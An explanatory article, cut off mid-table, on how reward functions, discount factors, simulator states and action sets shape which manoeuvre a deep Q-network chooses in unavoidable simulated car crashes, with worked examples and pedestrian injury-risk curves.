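# Training deep Q-networks to choose manoeuvres in unavoidable car crashes: rewards for harm, property loss and survival

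## What a car learns from rewards in a simulated crash

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. Researchers have applied it to driving, mostly in simulators, where crashes do no real damage. Some of this work deals with unavoidable crashes, in which every manoeuvre still open to the car (braking, steering, accelerating or some mix) ends in a collision, but the program must still choose one. A deep Q-network, a kind of neural network, learns which to choose from a reward function, the formula that produces the scores. For crashes, the people who design that formula must decide what numbers to assign to injury, death and property damage.

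### Why a working car can still crash

The transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) knew of no published work on how a highly automated car should crash, and argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that the field needed some. He wrote that even a perfect automated car will occasionally crash, that what it does just beforehand will sometimes have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

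Better engineering can reduce hardware and software failures, but the behaviour of other road users is a harder problem. Goodall borrowed the idea of an inevitable collision state from robotics, where Fraichard and Asama had defined it as a state from which every path the machine could take leads to a collision. A robot can avoid such states by checking its planned path, as long as the things around it behave predictably, but drivers, pedestrians and wildlife often do not. Goodall gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete knowledge and instant reactions, the car could not avoid some kind of collision.

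Something similar happened in Phoenix on 16 November 2026. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes surveillance video of a truck driving at high speed into driverless Waymo taxis that had stopped at an intersection. Many serious Waymo crashes are similar. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a light.

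These figures support Goodall's first claim but offer little support for his second. In 60 of the 78 crashes in the Waymo reports, another road user either ran into the back of the taxi or hit it from another side while it stood still. A car standing in a queue has almost no choice of manoeuvre. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a preprint on crash ethics, describes every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about a forced choice between victims, but the Waymo reports do not support that description.

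A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is more relevant here because the car was moving and could still act. A child came out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The company's own model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

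The company and the regulator start assessing the car's driving at different moments. Once the child is in the road, the crash may well be unavoidable, but the car might have avoided it by slowing down a few seconds earlier. Software that trains only on the final second can learn to choose a better manoeuvre in a crash, but not to slow down near a school.

### A decision made in advance

Just before a crash, a human driver has little time, a narrow field of view and little experience of handling the car at its limits. A computer can compare several paths, but as Goodall pointed out, its choice comes from logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. This matters mainly when every path hurts someone, because the programmer has then decided in advance who bears the risk.

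Goodall adapted an example from Gary Marcus. A bus veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can steer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can meet the bus head-on, in a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus swings back into its own lane. That is unlikely, and if the bus stays put the two vehicles collide at their corners, which carries a greater risk of injury than the head-on crash. To choose, the car needs some quantity to minimise, and Goodall wrote down a primitive one:

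f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a path the car could take, with its possible outcomes, x is one of those outcomes, P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path, and s(x) is a number for how bad the outcome would be. The sum is the expected harm of the path. Working out the possible paths and the probabilities of their outcomes is the hardest technical task, and choosing s is the hardest moral one because it puts death, injury and damage to a car on a single scale.

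The scale is easy to get wrong. If s is a cost in dollars, the car will aim for the cheaper of two vehicles. It will also hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, so people who paid for safety become the targets. More information can make this worse. Goodall cites an analysis of US fatality data in which a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age when their cars collided. A car with facial recognition could lower its expected harm by acting on such facts, which many people would find disturbing. Fixed rules also cause problems. For example, a literal ban on harming humans would forbid sudden braking, because braking can cause whiplash.

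If software learns ethics from people, programmers don't have to write out every rule, but Goodall saw two dangers in this approach. The software may copy what drivers do, such as pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, instead of what they believe is right. A neural network's decisions also come without explanations, so a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own customers, and investigators would discover it only from long-term crash trends.

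His proposal combines the approaches in three phases, each to begin when the technology allows. Phase 1 uses rational rules that reward the least overall damage. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on these rules openly, starting from principles few people dispute: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, get priority for protection. A separate safety metric would settle cases the rules leave open, such as when two paths lead to similar injuries. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car would brake and take evasive action.

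In phase 2, a neural network trains on simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes. Humans score the possible actions without the time pressure of a real crash, and the phase 1 rules still apply as boundaries. Phase 3 adds explanations in natural language so that engineers can find out why a car behaved as it did and correct it. Goodall hoped to produce these explanations by extracting readable rules from the network, a technique he described as still at the research stage.

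A deep Q-network with a crash reward doesn't fit neatly into any of the phases. It is a neural network, as in phase 2, but it learns from a formula much like the one above rather than from people's judgements of particular crashes. *The Ethical Decision Head*, which trains on human feedback, is closer to what Goodall had in mind. The network also has no fixed rules as safeguards unless the designers add them, and it outputs a score for each manoeuvre without an explanation.

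### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides time into short steps. At each step the learning program, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, the state s. In a crash, the state might include the car's speed, the distance to a pedestrian and the position of a parked car. The agent then chooses a manoeuvre, or action, a. The simulator computes the new state s′ and a reward r, which is negative when the result is bad. The rule that maps each state to a manoeuvre is the policy, and training is the search for a policy that yields more reward.

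The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 100 points counts as 90 if it arrives one step later and as about 35 if it arrives ten steps later.

The Q-value of a manoeuvre is the expected discounted total from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. If the policy afterwards is the best one possible, the usual symbol is Q*. These best values obey a rule known as the Bellman optimality equation, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took as their starting point:

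Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The symbol E means an average over what might happen next, and max means the highest value among the manoeuvres a′ available in the new state. A manoeuvre's Q-value is therefore the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best manoeuvre the car can make next. If the manoeuvre ends in the crash and the simulation stops there, there is no next state, so the Q-value is the expected reward alone.

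For a small problem, a computer can keep the Q-values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each manoeuvre, and apply the equation repeatedly until the entries converge to the right values. Mnih and colleagues call this totally impractical for problems like theirs, because it estimates every situation separately. If ten measurements describe a crash scene and each can take twenty values, the table has about ten trillion rows, and what the car learns about a pedestrian 12 metres away doesn't change its estimates for one at 12.5 metres.

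A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and estimates a Q-value for every manoeuvre in a single pass, and the car takes the manoeuvre with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimates towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, the network can also estimate Q-values for states that did not appear in training.

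Mnih and colleagues built a network that played seven Atari video games. Its only inputs were the screen pixels, the changes in score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

### The parked-car example

A network that chooses how to crash has no more information about people than the Atari-playing network had about submarines. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that cannot stop in time. The car has two possible manoeuvres: it can brake in a straight line and hit the pedestrian, or brake while steering and hit an empty parked car. The reward function subtracts one point for every $1,000 of property damage. It also subtracts the probability of a serious injury multiplied by a reward weight, which sets how much an injury counts.

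| | Brake straight | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| What the car hits | Pedestrian | Empty parked car |
| Chance of serious injury | 10% (pedestrian) | 2% (car's occupant) |
| Property damage | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Reward with an injury weight of 1,000 | −101 | −40 |
| Reward with an injury weight of 100 | −11 | −22 |

With the injury weight at 1,000, the best policy steers into the parked car. With the weight at 100, and the same street, car and training method, it hits the pedestrian, because that scores −11 and hitting the parked car scores −22. The switch comes at a weight of 237.5, which on this scale means valuing a serious injury at $237,500. If the designer leaves injury out of the formula altogether, hitting the pedestrian scores −1 and hitting the parked car scores −20, so the policy again hits the pedestrian. The network chooses the higher score in each case, without malice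 or indifference to human life, since it has no concept of either.

The discount factor can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose that braking straight delays the collision by ten steps, while steering hits the parked car at once. With γ at 0.9 and the injury weight back at 1,000, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian shrinks from −101 to about −35, which is better than the −40 for hitting the parked car. So the car hits the pedestrian, even though the designer chose a weight that was meant to protect her. In a crash, γ also affects how much a harm counts when it comes a moment later, though a designer might easily think of it as just a technical setting.

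### Three ways to get the wrong manoeuvre

Suppose, then, that a trained network hits the pedestrian. Before anyone can fix it, they have to know which of three things went wrong.

The reward may not reflect the values its designers intended. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises, and they recommend judging a reward function separately from the algorithm that will train on it. When they did this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of the reward functions failed the first few of their basic checks. One function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards,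 only a list of manual checks that are hard to carry out because driving is so complex.

Alternatively, the reward is fine and training has missed the best policy for it. Q-learning's values are guaranteed to settle when they are stored in a table. Mnih and colleagues warn that earlier researchers had found Q-learning could diverge with neural networks, so that the estimates grow without limit instead of improving. The parked-car example suggests a way to tell a training failure from a bad reward. With the weight at 1,000 and both collisions immediate, a one-line rule that always steers into the parked car scores −40. A network that scores −101 has plainly failed to learn, and better training should help. With the weight at 100, hitting the pedestrian is the best policy, so more training will only make the network hit her more reliably.

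That comparison, including the 10% and the 2% in the example, depends on the simulator's physics, which may not match real roads. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, and lists the transfer from simulation to real streets among the problems that remain open. If the simulated tyres grip better in the rain than real tyres do, a manoeuvre that ends against an empty parked car in the simulator could end, on a wet street, with the car sliding sideways into the pedestrian. This could happen even if the designers chose the right weights and the network learned exactly what they intended.

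## Building the crash scenario, the state and the set of manoeuvres

So far, the parked-car example is only a table of invented numbers. To train a network on it, a designer has to build the street in a simulator, place the car and the pedestrian, and decide what the agent observes, which commands it can give and when each attempt ends. Some of these choices determine what the car will do, regardless of the reward weights.

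### What CARLA computes

In *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025) trained a deep Q-network on dangerous street scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. CARLA's server computes the physics and draws the scene, while a separate client program runs the agent. At each step the client reads the state of the simulated world and sends back a driving command. According to Delavari and colleagues, the physics covers wheel friction, suspension and the car's centre of mass, and CARLA also provides maps, traffic, pedestrians and weather. Vakili and colleagues ran it in synchronous mode, in which the server waits for the client before computing the next step, so a slow network does not delay the simulated car's response as it would on a real road.

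For a crash reward, the most important sensor is the collision detector. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, it returns the time and location of each collision, the two objects that touched and the impulse, which is the force of the contact added up over its duration. It does not return injury, repair cost or impact speed. A designer can get the speed from the velocities just before contact, but needs a separate formula to turn it into a probability of injury. The pedestrian code in CARLA's *WalkerBase.h* includes a function named Kill that takes an impact velocity, but it returns no value, so it cannot supply that probability.

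### A crash with no way out

Vakili and colleagues built three scenes. In the first, the car approaches an intersection where the traffic lights have failed. In the second, a cyclist swerves into its lane, and in the third, a child chasing a ball runs out from behind a parked vehicle. They varied the starting positions and speeds slightly so that the network could not memorise one sequence of events. All three scenes are dangerous, but a crash can be avoided in some runs.

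Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018) made the collision much harder to escape in *TrolleyMod v1.0*, a modified version of CARLA for recording how people choose between victims. The car accelerates by itself, the driver can only swerve left or right, and invisible barriers can close off any other path. The driver is forced to choose only because the car has no brakes, so a network trained with the same controls would never learn that braking helps.

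The parked-car example keeps the brakes. The car is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, when a pedestrian steps out 14 m ahead and freezes. If it brakes in a straight line with a deceleration a of 8 m/s², its speed v after a distance d follows from its starting speed v₀:

v² = v₀² − 2ad = 16.67² − 2 · 8 · 14 = 278 − 224 = 54

So v is about 7.3 m/s, or 26 km/h, when the car hits her. Stopping would take v₀²/2a, or 17.4 m, which is 3.4 m more than the distance available.

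If the car swerves without braking, it covers the 14 m in 14/16.67 = 0.84 seconds. In that time, a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² moves it ½ · 7 · 0.84² = 2.5 m. That is far enough to miss the pedestrian, but a parked car stands level with her on one side. On the other, a wall runs so close to the lane that a car steering towards it would scrape along the wall and still hit her.

The car can't brake at full strength while swerving, because its tyres share a limited amount of grip between slowing and turning. If the total is 8 m/s² and turning takes 7, the braking available is √(8² − 7²) = 3.9 m/s², by Pythagoras' theorem. The car is then still doing about 47 km/h when it reaches the parked car. The agent has to choose between a fairly slow collision with a person and a much faster one with an empty vehicle.

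To show that the crash is unavoidable, the designer has to rule out every path, not just these two. Say the car is 1.8 m wide and the pedestrian, standing in the middle of its path, is 0.5 m wide. To miss her, the car has to shift sideways by at least half the combined width of car and pedestrian, or 1.15 m. If there is only 1 m between the car's path and the parked car, any shift that misses her hits the parked car. Since the car can't stop in time either, no combination of steering and braking avoids a crash.

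With a gap of 1.5 m, the argument fails. The car could steer towards the parked car for 0.42 seconds and then away from it for another 0.42 seconds. That shifts it by 7 · 0.42² = 1.23 m and leaves it pointing straight ahead, in the space between the pedestrian and the parked car. A test that holds each command until the car hits something would miss this escape. Eight choices in a row from nine commands already give about 43 million sequences, so testing them all is a lot of work. A geometric argument is easier where one exists, and otherwise the designer needs a search program.

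Whether a crash is unavoidable also depends on what we assume everyone else will do. This one is unavoidable only if the pedestrian stays where she is. If she kept walking at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary pace, she would cover 1.6 m in the 1.17 seconds the braking car takes to reach her, and it would miss her.

### What the agent observes

In the study by Vakili and colleagues, the state includes the car's position, velocity, acceleration and heading. For each nearby object, it adds the distance, relative velocity and type, such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. It also includes traffic signals and road layout where available, with a flag for places where the signals have failed and the usual rules are unreliable. The network receives all this as one list of numbers, scaled to similar ranges.

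Other designers use camera images or much shorter lists. Delavari and colleagues found designs that use only four to six numbers for simple steering or speed control, and more than twenty where other vehicles matter. Many designers measure everything relative to the car, so that the network doesn't have to learn each street separately. Many also include several recent observations, because a single one may not show how things are moving.

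A fixed-length list of objects limits how many people the agent can take into account. If the list only has room for the three nearest objects, a group of five pedestrians can produce the same input as a group of three. The network then gives each manoeuvre the same Q-value in both cases, even if the reward function penalises each injury separately.

The state also determines which moral distinctions a policy can make. The network can learn to steer away from a pedestrian and towards a parked car only if the state includes each object's type; otherwise, its input contains just two obstacles at two distances. An age field would let the policy discriminate by age, which the law may forbid. In the scene with the ball, Vakili and colleagues model the child as a pedestrian, so their network cannot treat a child differently from an adult standing in the same place.

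Age would be easy to add because CARLA's *PedestrianParameters.h* (2026) assigns each pedestrian a gender and an age class (child, teenager, adult or elderly), along with a setting for whether the pedestrian can use a wheelchair. TrolleyMod also stores the size of a pedestrian's group and traits such as pregnancy or disability.

Leaving age out of the state does not remove its influence if the reward still depends on it. Suppose that half the pedestrians in training are children, and that the penalty is 200 points for hitting a child and 100 for hitting an adult. A network that can't observe age will learn a penalty of about 150 for everyone. If children move faster than adults, however, the network may partly infer age from speed, because pedestrians in CARLA have their own speed settings and the state includes relative velocity. To treat everyone equally, the designer has to keep age out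 of the reward as well.

The car in the parked-car example is empty, but if the state only contains the type "vehicle", the network can't distinguish it from a car with a family inside. It will learn an average penalty for the stationary cars it hits in training. If nearly all of those are empty, it will steer into an occupied car as readily as an empty one.

All of this assumes the numbers in the state are correct. Vakili and colleagues assumed perfect detection of pedestrians and accurate distances and speeds, but they acknowledge that real sensors can miss a child who darts out or mistake one object for another. If the car in the example detects the pedestrian 0.2 seconds late, it travels another 3.3 m before braking, and the impact speed rises from 26 to 37 km/h.

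Designers can make the simulated sensors less reliable. According to CARLA's documentation, its simulated lidar, which measures distances with lasers, loses 45% of its points at random by default, and another setting adds noise to the rest. Delavari and colleagues also describe a training method that splits the program in two. The first part drives the car and receives only a camera image and the car's speed, while the second receives exact distances and evaluates the first part's actions. The driving part therefore can't learn to rely on measurements that a real car wouldn't have.

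### The nine manoeuvres

A deep Q-network produces one Q-value for each manoeuvre, so it needs a finite list to choose from. Vakili and colleagues used nine:

| Manoeuvre | Brake | Steer | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn left | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn left and accelerate | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Turn left and brake | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
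| Turn right and accelerate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right and brake | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The brake and the throttle are each either fully on or off. Steering is either straight ahead or at the maximum angle to one side, which the researchers limited to keep the car stable. The manoeuvres are all the combinations of these settings except those that brake and accelerate at once.

Discretising the controls in this way removes intermediate commands, such as gentle braking or a slight turn. An agent that picks a new command several times a second can approximate some of them. For instance, braking at every other step slows the car about half as hard as braking continuously. But the agent cannot directly choose how the tyres divide their grip between braking and turning. Full braking combined with a hard turn can require more grip than the tyres have, and the result then depends on the simulator's tyre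 physics.

Delavari and colleagues found sets that range from fewer than ten commands to 190. Larger sets give finer control but slow training, because the agent has to try each command in enough situations to estimate its value. Some designers avoid this problem by having the agent choose a target, such as a speed or a lane, and leaving the pedals and steering to a conventional controller.

If a less harmful manoeuvre is missing from the list, the agent can't learn it, and its choice between victims may change. Suppose the car can brake or steer but not both at once, so it hits the parked car at about 60 km/h instead of 47. In the earlier table, the occupant's chance of serious injury in that collision was 2%. If the extra speed raised it above 8.1%, hitting the parked car would score worse than −101, and the agent would hit the pedestrian instead, even with the injury weight at 1,000.

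The problem is the missing manoeuvre, although an observer might conclude that the designer had put the occupant first. A higher injury weight might send the car back towards the parked car, but still at 60 km/h. TrolleyMod's controls would similarly worsen the other collision, because without a brake the car would hit the pedestrian at 60 km/h or more, instead of 26 km/h.

One way to find such gaps is to search a much finer set of commands from the same starting position, with several levels of braking and many steering angles. If the best result is far less harmful than anything the nine manoeuvres can achieve, the list needs another manoeuvre.

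### When an episode ends

An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to the end of the simulation. Delavari and colleagues list the usual reasons for ending one: the car collides with something, reaches its destination, leaves the road, stands still for too long or runs out of time. Vakili and colleagues do not state which rule they used.

Ending the episode at the first collision is simple, but it leaves later collisions out of the reward. If the car glanced off the parked car and then hit the pedestrian, the reward would include the damage to the parked car and the risk to the occupant, but not the harm to the pedestrian, so the agent would learn that this was a good manoeuvre.

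The designer can let the simulation run until everything has come to rest, but the reward should then count each injured person and each damaged object only once. CARLA can register several collisions in a single step, and a car that scrapes along a wall may trigger the collision detector repeatedly. If every record carried a penalty, a long scrape could be penalised more than a single fatal impact.

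### The objection to trolley-type scenarios

Vakili and colleagues cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) for the view that trolley problems can miss the nuances of real traffic, and that researchers should study the everyday ethical problems of automated cars instead.

In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) bases her objection to trolley problems on how the software works. In a trolley problem, a person makes one choice and knows what each option will lead to, whereas an automated car makes a long series of choices with incomplete information. Its sensors have a limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing it. Roff expects such cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the car has no direct access to the true state, so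 it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. It updates the belief with every observation and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Roff adds that a car could learn to handle a dilemma only after hundreds or thousands of repetitions, and only if someone had already specified the right answer.

Roff's criticisms only partly apply to a deep Q-network, which chooses again at every step and can allow for uncertain outcomes by calculating expected harm. But perfect detection removes most of the uncertainty she describes. A network that has always received the correct object type won't learn to slow down for a shape at the kerb that might be a child or a bin. She is also right that training can't discover the correct moral answer, because the designer has already put one into the reward function.

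One reply is that cars distribute risk even in ordinary manoeuvres. When a car overtakes a cyclist, for example, a wider gap makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) agree that people's claims to safety can conflict in a risky manoeuvre as well as in an inevitable collision. But they think that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim at once, for instance by driving more slowly around cyclists.

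Who is right depends on whether a claim to safety requires that nobody gets hurt or that nobody bears any added risk. A careful car can meet the first requirement on most journeys, but no moving car can meet the second.

The parked-car example gives some support to both sides. At 50 km/h, the car would have stopped in about 12 m, avoiding the dilemma. This supports the critics, because the most important decision came before the pedestrian stepped out. But choosing a speed also meant trading her safety against the occupants' time, which raises the same kind of question as the crash. An agent could learn to make that trade-off if episodes began several seconds earlier, with a pedestrian hidden behind the parked cars in some runs and nobody there in others. The reward function would then need to assign a value to the delay as well as the harm.

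## Measuring injury, survival and property damage as reward terms

A reward function for crashes needs the probability of injury or death and the cost of the damage, neither of which the CARLA simulator supplies. Designers calculate both from the speeds and impulse of each collision, using formulas that they either fit to data from real crashes or assume, and any error in these formulas carries over into what the network learns.

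### Change of velocity and impact speed

The usual measure of crash severity for people inside a vehicle is Δv, the change in the vehicle's velocity from just before the impact to just after it. The occupants go through roughly the same change in a fraction of a second, so a larger Δv tends to mean worse injuries. A designer can calculate Δv by dividing CARLA's impulse by the vehicle's mass. For a 1,500 kg car and an impulse of 9,800 newton-seconds, Δv is 9,800/1,500 ≈ 6.5 m/s, or 23.5 km/h.

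Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained a car in CARLA to brake and steer when a collision was at most 1.5 seconds away. For car occupants, they used an older formula by Joksch, with Δv in miles per hour and the result capped at 1:

P = (Δv / 71)⁴

Doubling Δv multiplies the risk by 16. At 23.5 km/h (14.6 mph), the risk is about 0.2%. Porav and Newman introduce the formula as the risk of severe injury and then call it the risk of fatal injury. Their reward adds this number to the pedestrian's risk of death, so if the formula measures severe injury, the reward gives an occupant's severe injury, such as a broken pelvis, the same weight as a pedestrian's death.

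For pedestrians, researchers use impact speed instead of change in velocity (Δv). The two are close because a pedestrian is much lighter than a car. If a 75 kg pedestrian and a 1,500 kg car move together after the impact, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 95% of their speed difference and the car's by 5%. Crash investigators can also estimate impact speed more easily than the pedestrian's Δv.

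A simulator provides the car's exact speed, but the designer has to record it at the moment of impact. Under full braking at 8 m/s², a car loses 0.4 m/s, or 1.4 km/h, in a simulation step of 0.05 seconds. If a pedestrian's odds of dying rise by 11% for each km/h, as in the largest review of pedestrian crashes discussed below, a reading taken one step early overstates those odds by about 16%. A reading taken one step late can be far less accurate, because it may record the speed after the crash.

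### Risk curves for pedestrians

An injury risk curve converts speed into probability. Researchers collect real crashes, estimate each impact speed, note who died, and fit an S-shaped formula to the results. Porav and Newman took theirs from German crash data, with v in km/h:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives a 1% risk of death at 26 km/h, the speed at which the braking car hits the pedestrian in the parked-car example, and an 18% risk at 60 km/h.

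Martin and Wu (2018), in *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared*, chose a different shape. Their data covered all fatal crashes in France in 2011 and one in twenty of that year's injuries on the road, with extra weight for minor injuries that the police tend to miss. They fitted a complementary log-log curve, which has this form:

P = 1 − exp(−exp(a + bv²))

The constants a and b come from the data. Speed is squared because the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed. This curve gets very close to 100% above 80 km/h, where the German formula still gives only 57%. The risk of death doubles between 30 and 40 km/h and rises sixfold between 30 and 50, although the curve looks almost flat below 50. According to *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), about 85% of collisions with pedestrians happen below 50 km/h. A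 crash policy will therefore make most of its choices at speeds where the risk looks small but changes considerably with a difference of a few km/h.

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 20 earlier studies, 15 of them on deaths. More recently, Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted new curves to 202 American crashes from 2015 to 2022. The results differ widely:

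| Impact speed at which the risk of death reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | 37 km/h | 59 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller | 50 km/h | 68 km/h | 86 km/h |
| German curve in Porav and Newman | 52 km/h | 77 km/h | 101 km/h |

A pedestrian hit at 59 km/h has a 50% risk of death on the first curve, about 25% on the second and 17% on the third.

Much of the disagreement comes from which crashes get into the data. Investigators are more likely to attend a severe crash than a mild one, so a raw sample contains too many deaths. Hussain and colleagues illustrate this with an invented country where 10 out of 100 pedestrian crashes are fatal. A researcher who studies 20 of them, including 3 of the fatal ones, will estimate the risk of death at 15% instead of 10%. Early studies made this mistake and reported a risk of 80–90% at 60 km/h. Researchers can correct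 it by weighting each type of crash to match national statistics, but only 5 of the 20 pooled studies did. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias.

Monfort and Mueller did apply such weights, which makes their curve the better choice for a simulated American street, though it is still uncertain. Each extra km/h raises the odds of death by 9% to 20% (95% confidence interval), so an extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds by 2.4 to 6.2.

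The height of the car's front also affects the pedestrian's risk. As speed increased from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury rose from 9% to 52% for the median passenger car in the study's sample, but from 11% to 91% for the median pickup. A designer who changes the simulated car's body without changing the injury-risk curve may badly misjudge the risk to the pedestrian.

Monfort and Mueller excluded pedestrians under 16 and anyone hit by a part of the vehicle other than its front. Both exclusions affect crash policies, because one of the three scenes that Vakili and colleagues built has a child running into the road, and a car that swerves too late may hit a pedestrian with its side. The formula can still produce plausible numbers for these cases, but no crashes in the data support them.

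### Injuries short of death

Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 for minor to 6 for the most severe. A person's highest grade is called MAIS. Monfort and Mueller published separate formulas for the probability of moderate injury or worse (MAIS 2 and above), serious injury or worse (MAIS 3 and above) and death. For an average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample, a 26 km/h impact gives probabilities of about 33%, 12% and 0.5%, respectively. So at this speed, the probability of "injury" is almost three times as high if the reward's designer counts moderate injuries.

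The curve for serious injury includes deaths. If a reward has separate penalties for serious injury and death, the designer should subtract the probability of death from the probability of serious injury, or every death will also count as an injury. By the same formulas, a pedestrian has about a 51% chance of surviving with a serious injury at 60 km/h but only 16% at 80 km/h, because most seriously injured pedestrians die at the higher speed. If a reward function penalised survivable injuries but not deaths, the agent would learn to prefer the faster of these two impacts.

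*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) avoids the subtraction by using an ordered probit model. The model places every crash on a single scale of severity and divides that scale into slight, serious and fatal injury, so the probabilities always add up to 1. The study fitted separate models for cyclists and pedestrians, and the effect of speed was almost the same in both (coefficients of 0.032 and 0.033 per unit of speed).

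### Harm between vehicles of unequal mass

When two vehicles collide, the lighter one undergoes the larger change of velocity. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, who trained a car to brake between two others, built this into a simple measure of harm:

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · v²  and  H₂ = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂) · v²

Here v is the closing speed, the difference between the two speeds at contact, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Each vehicle's harm is the squared closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the total mass. If a 1,000 kg small car and a 2,000 kg SUV collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the small car's harm is ⅔ · 100 = 66.7 and the SUV's is ⅓ · 100 = 33.3, both in m²/s².

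The two numbers add up to 100, which is v². The sum is v² for any pair of masses, because the two shares always add up to 1. Since Wang and colleagues sum the harm over all the vehicles, mass drops out of the penalty for any single collision. A car choosing between hitting a small car and hitting a truck at the same closing speed gets the same penalty for both.

The actual risk doesn't cancel like that. If the vehicles move together after the impact, the small car's Δv is 24 km/h and the SUV's is 12 km/h. By Joksch's formula, the small car's driver is 16 times as likely to die as the SUV's driver, but under the harm measure the small car is only twice as badly off. The two drivers' risks add up to about 0.21%, compared with 0.12% for two vehicles of equal mass at the same closing speed.

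Real vehicles also bounce apart, which increases Δv. Wang and colleagues model this with a coefficient of restitution e, the vehicles' separation speed divided by their closing speed. They cite values of up to 0.3 for typical rear-end collisions. Because Δv grows by a factor of 1 + e, a value of 0.3 multiplies Joksch's risk by 1.3⁴, or almost three. The bounce also sets the speeds at which the vehicles may hit something else.

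That measure covers vehicles travelling in a line. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow for a collision at any angle α between the two directions of travel:

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

In a head-on crash, α is 180° and the square root equals the sum of the two speeds. In a rear-end crash, α is 0° and it equals their difference. Δv is then the input to a logistic curve, fitted to American crash reports, that gives the probability of an injury of MAIS 3 or above. The curve has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and it accounts for which part of the vehicle was hit. Unlike the harm measure in *How to Brake?*, it produces a probability, so a designer can apply it to each person in a car, whereas a vehicle-level score is the same for a van with one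 person inside as for one with six.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected Collision Avoidance Driving Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took a third approach and estimated the Injury Severity Score, a medical measure of a person's injuries as a whole:

ISS = exp(2.011 × 10⁻⁷ · ½MΔv² + α)

M is the car's mass, fixed at 1,500 kg, and this α is a constant that depends on which side of the car was damaged. The paper gives no unit for Δv next to the formula. Training would run without an error message in either km/h or m/s, but the choice greatly changes the reward. In km/h, a Δv of 60 raises the score by 72% compared with a Δv of almost zero. In m/s, the same crash raises it by only 4%, so the reward depends almost entirely on where the car was hit.

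### Numbers for the parked-car example

So far, the parked-car example has used a single injury probability for each manoeuvre. The fuller set of values below replaces it. These values are also invented, and "serious injury" means an injury the person survives.

| | Brake straight | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
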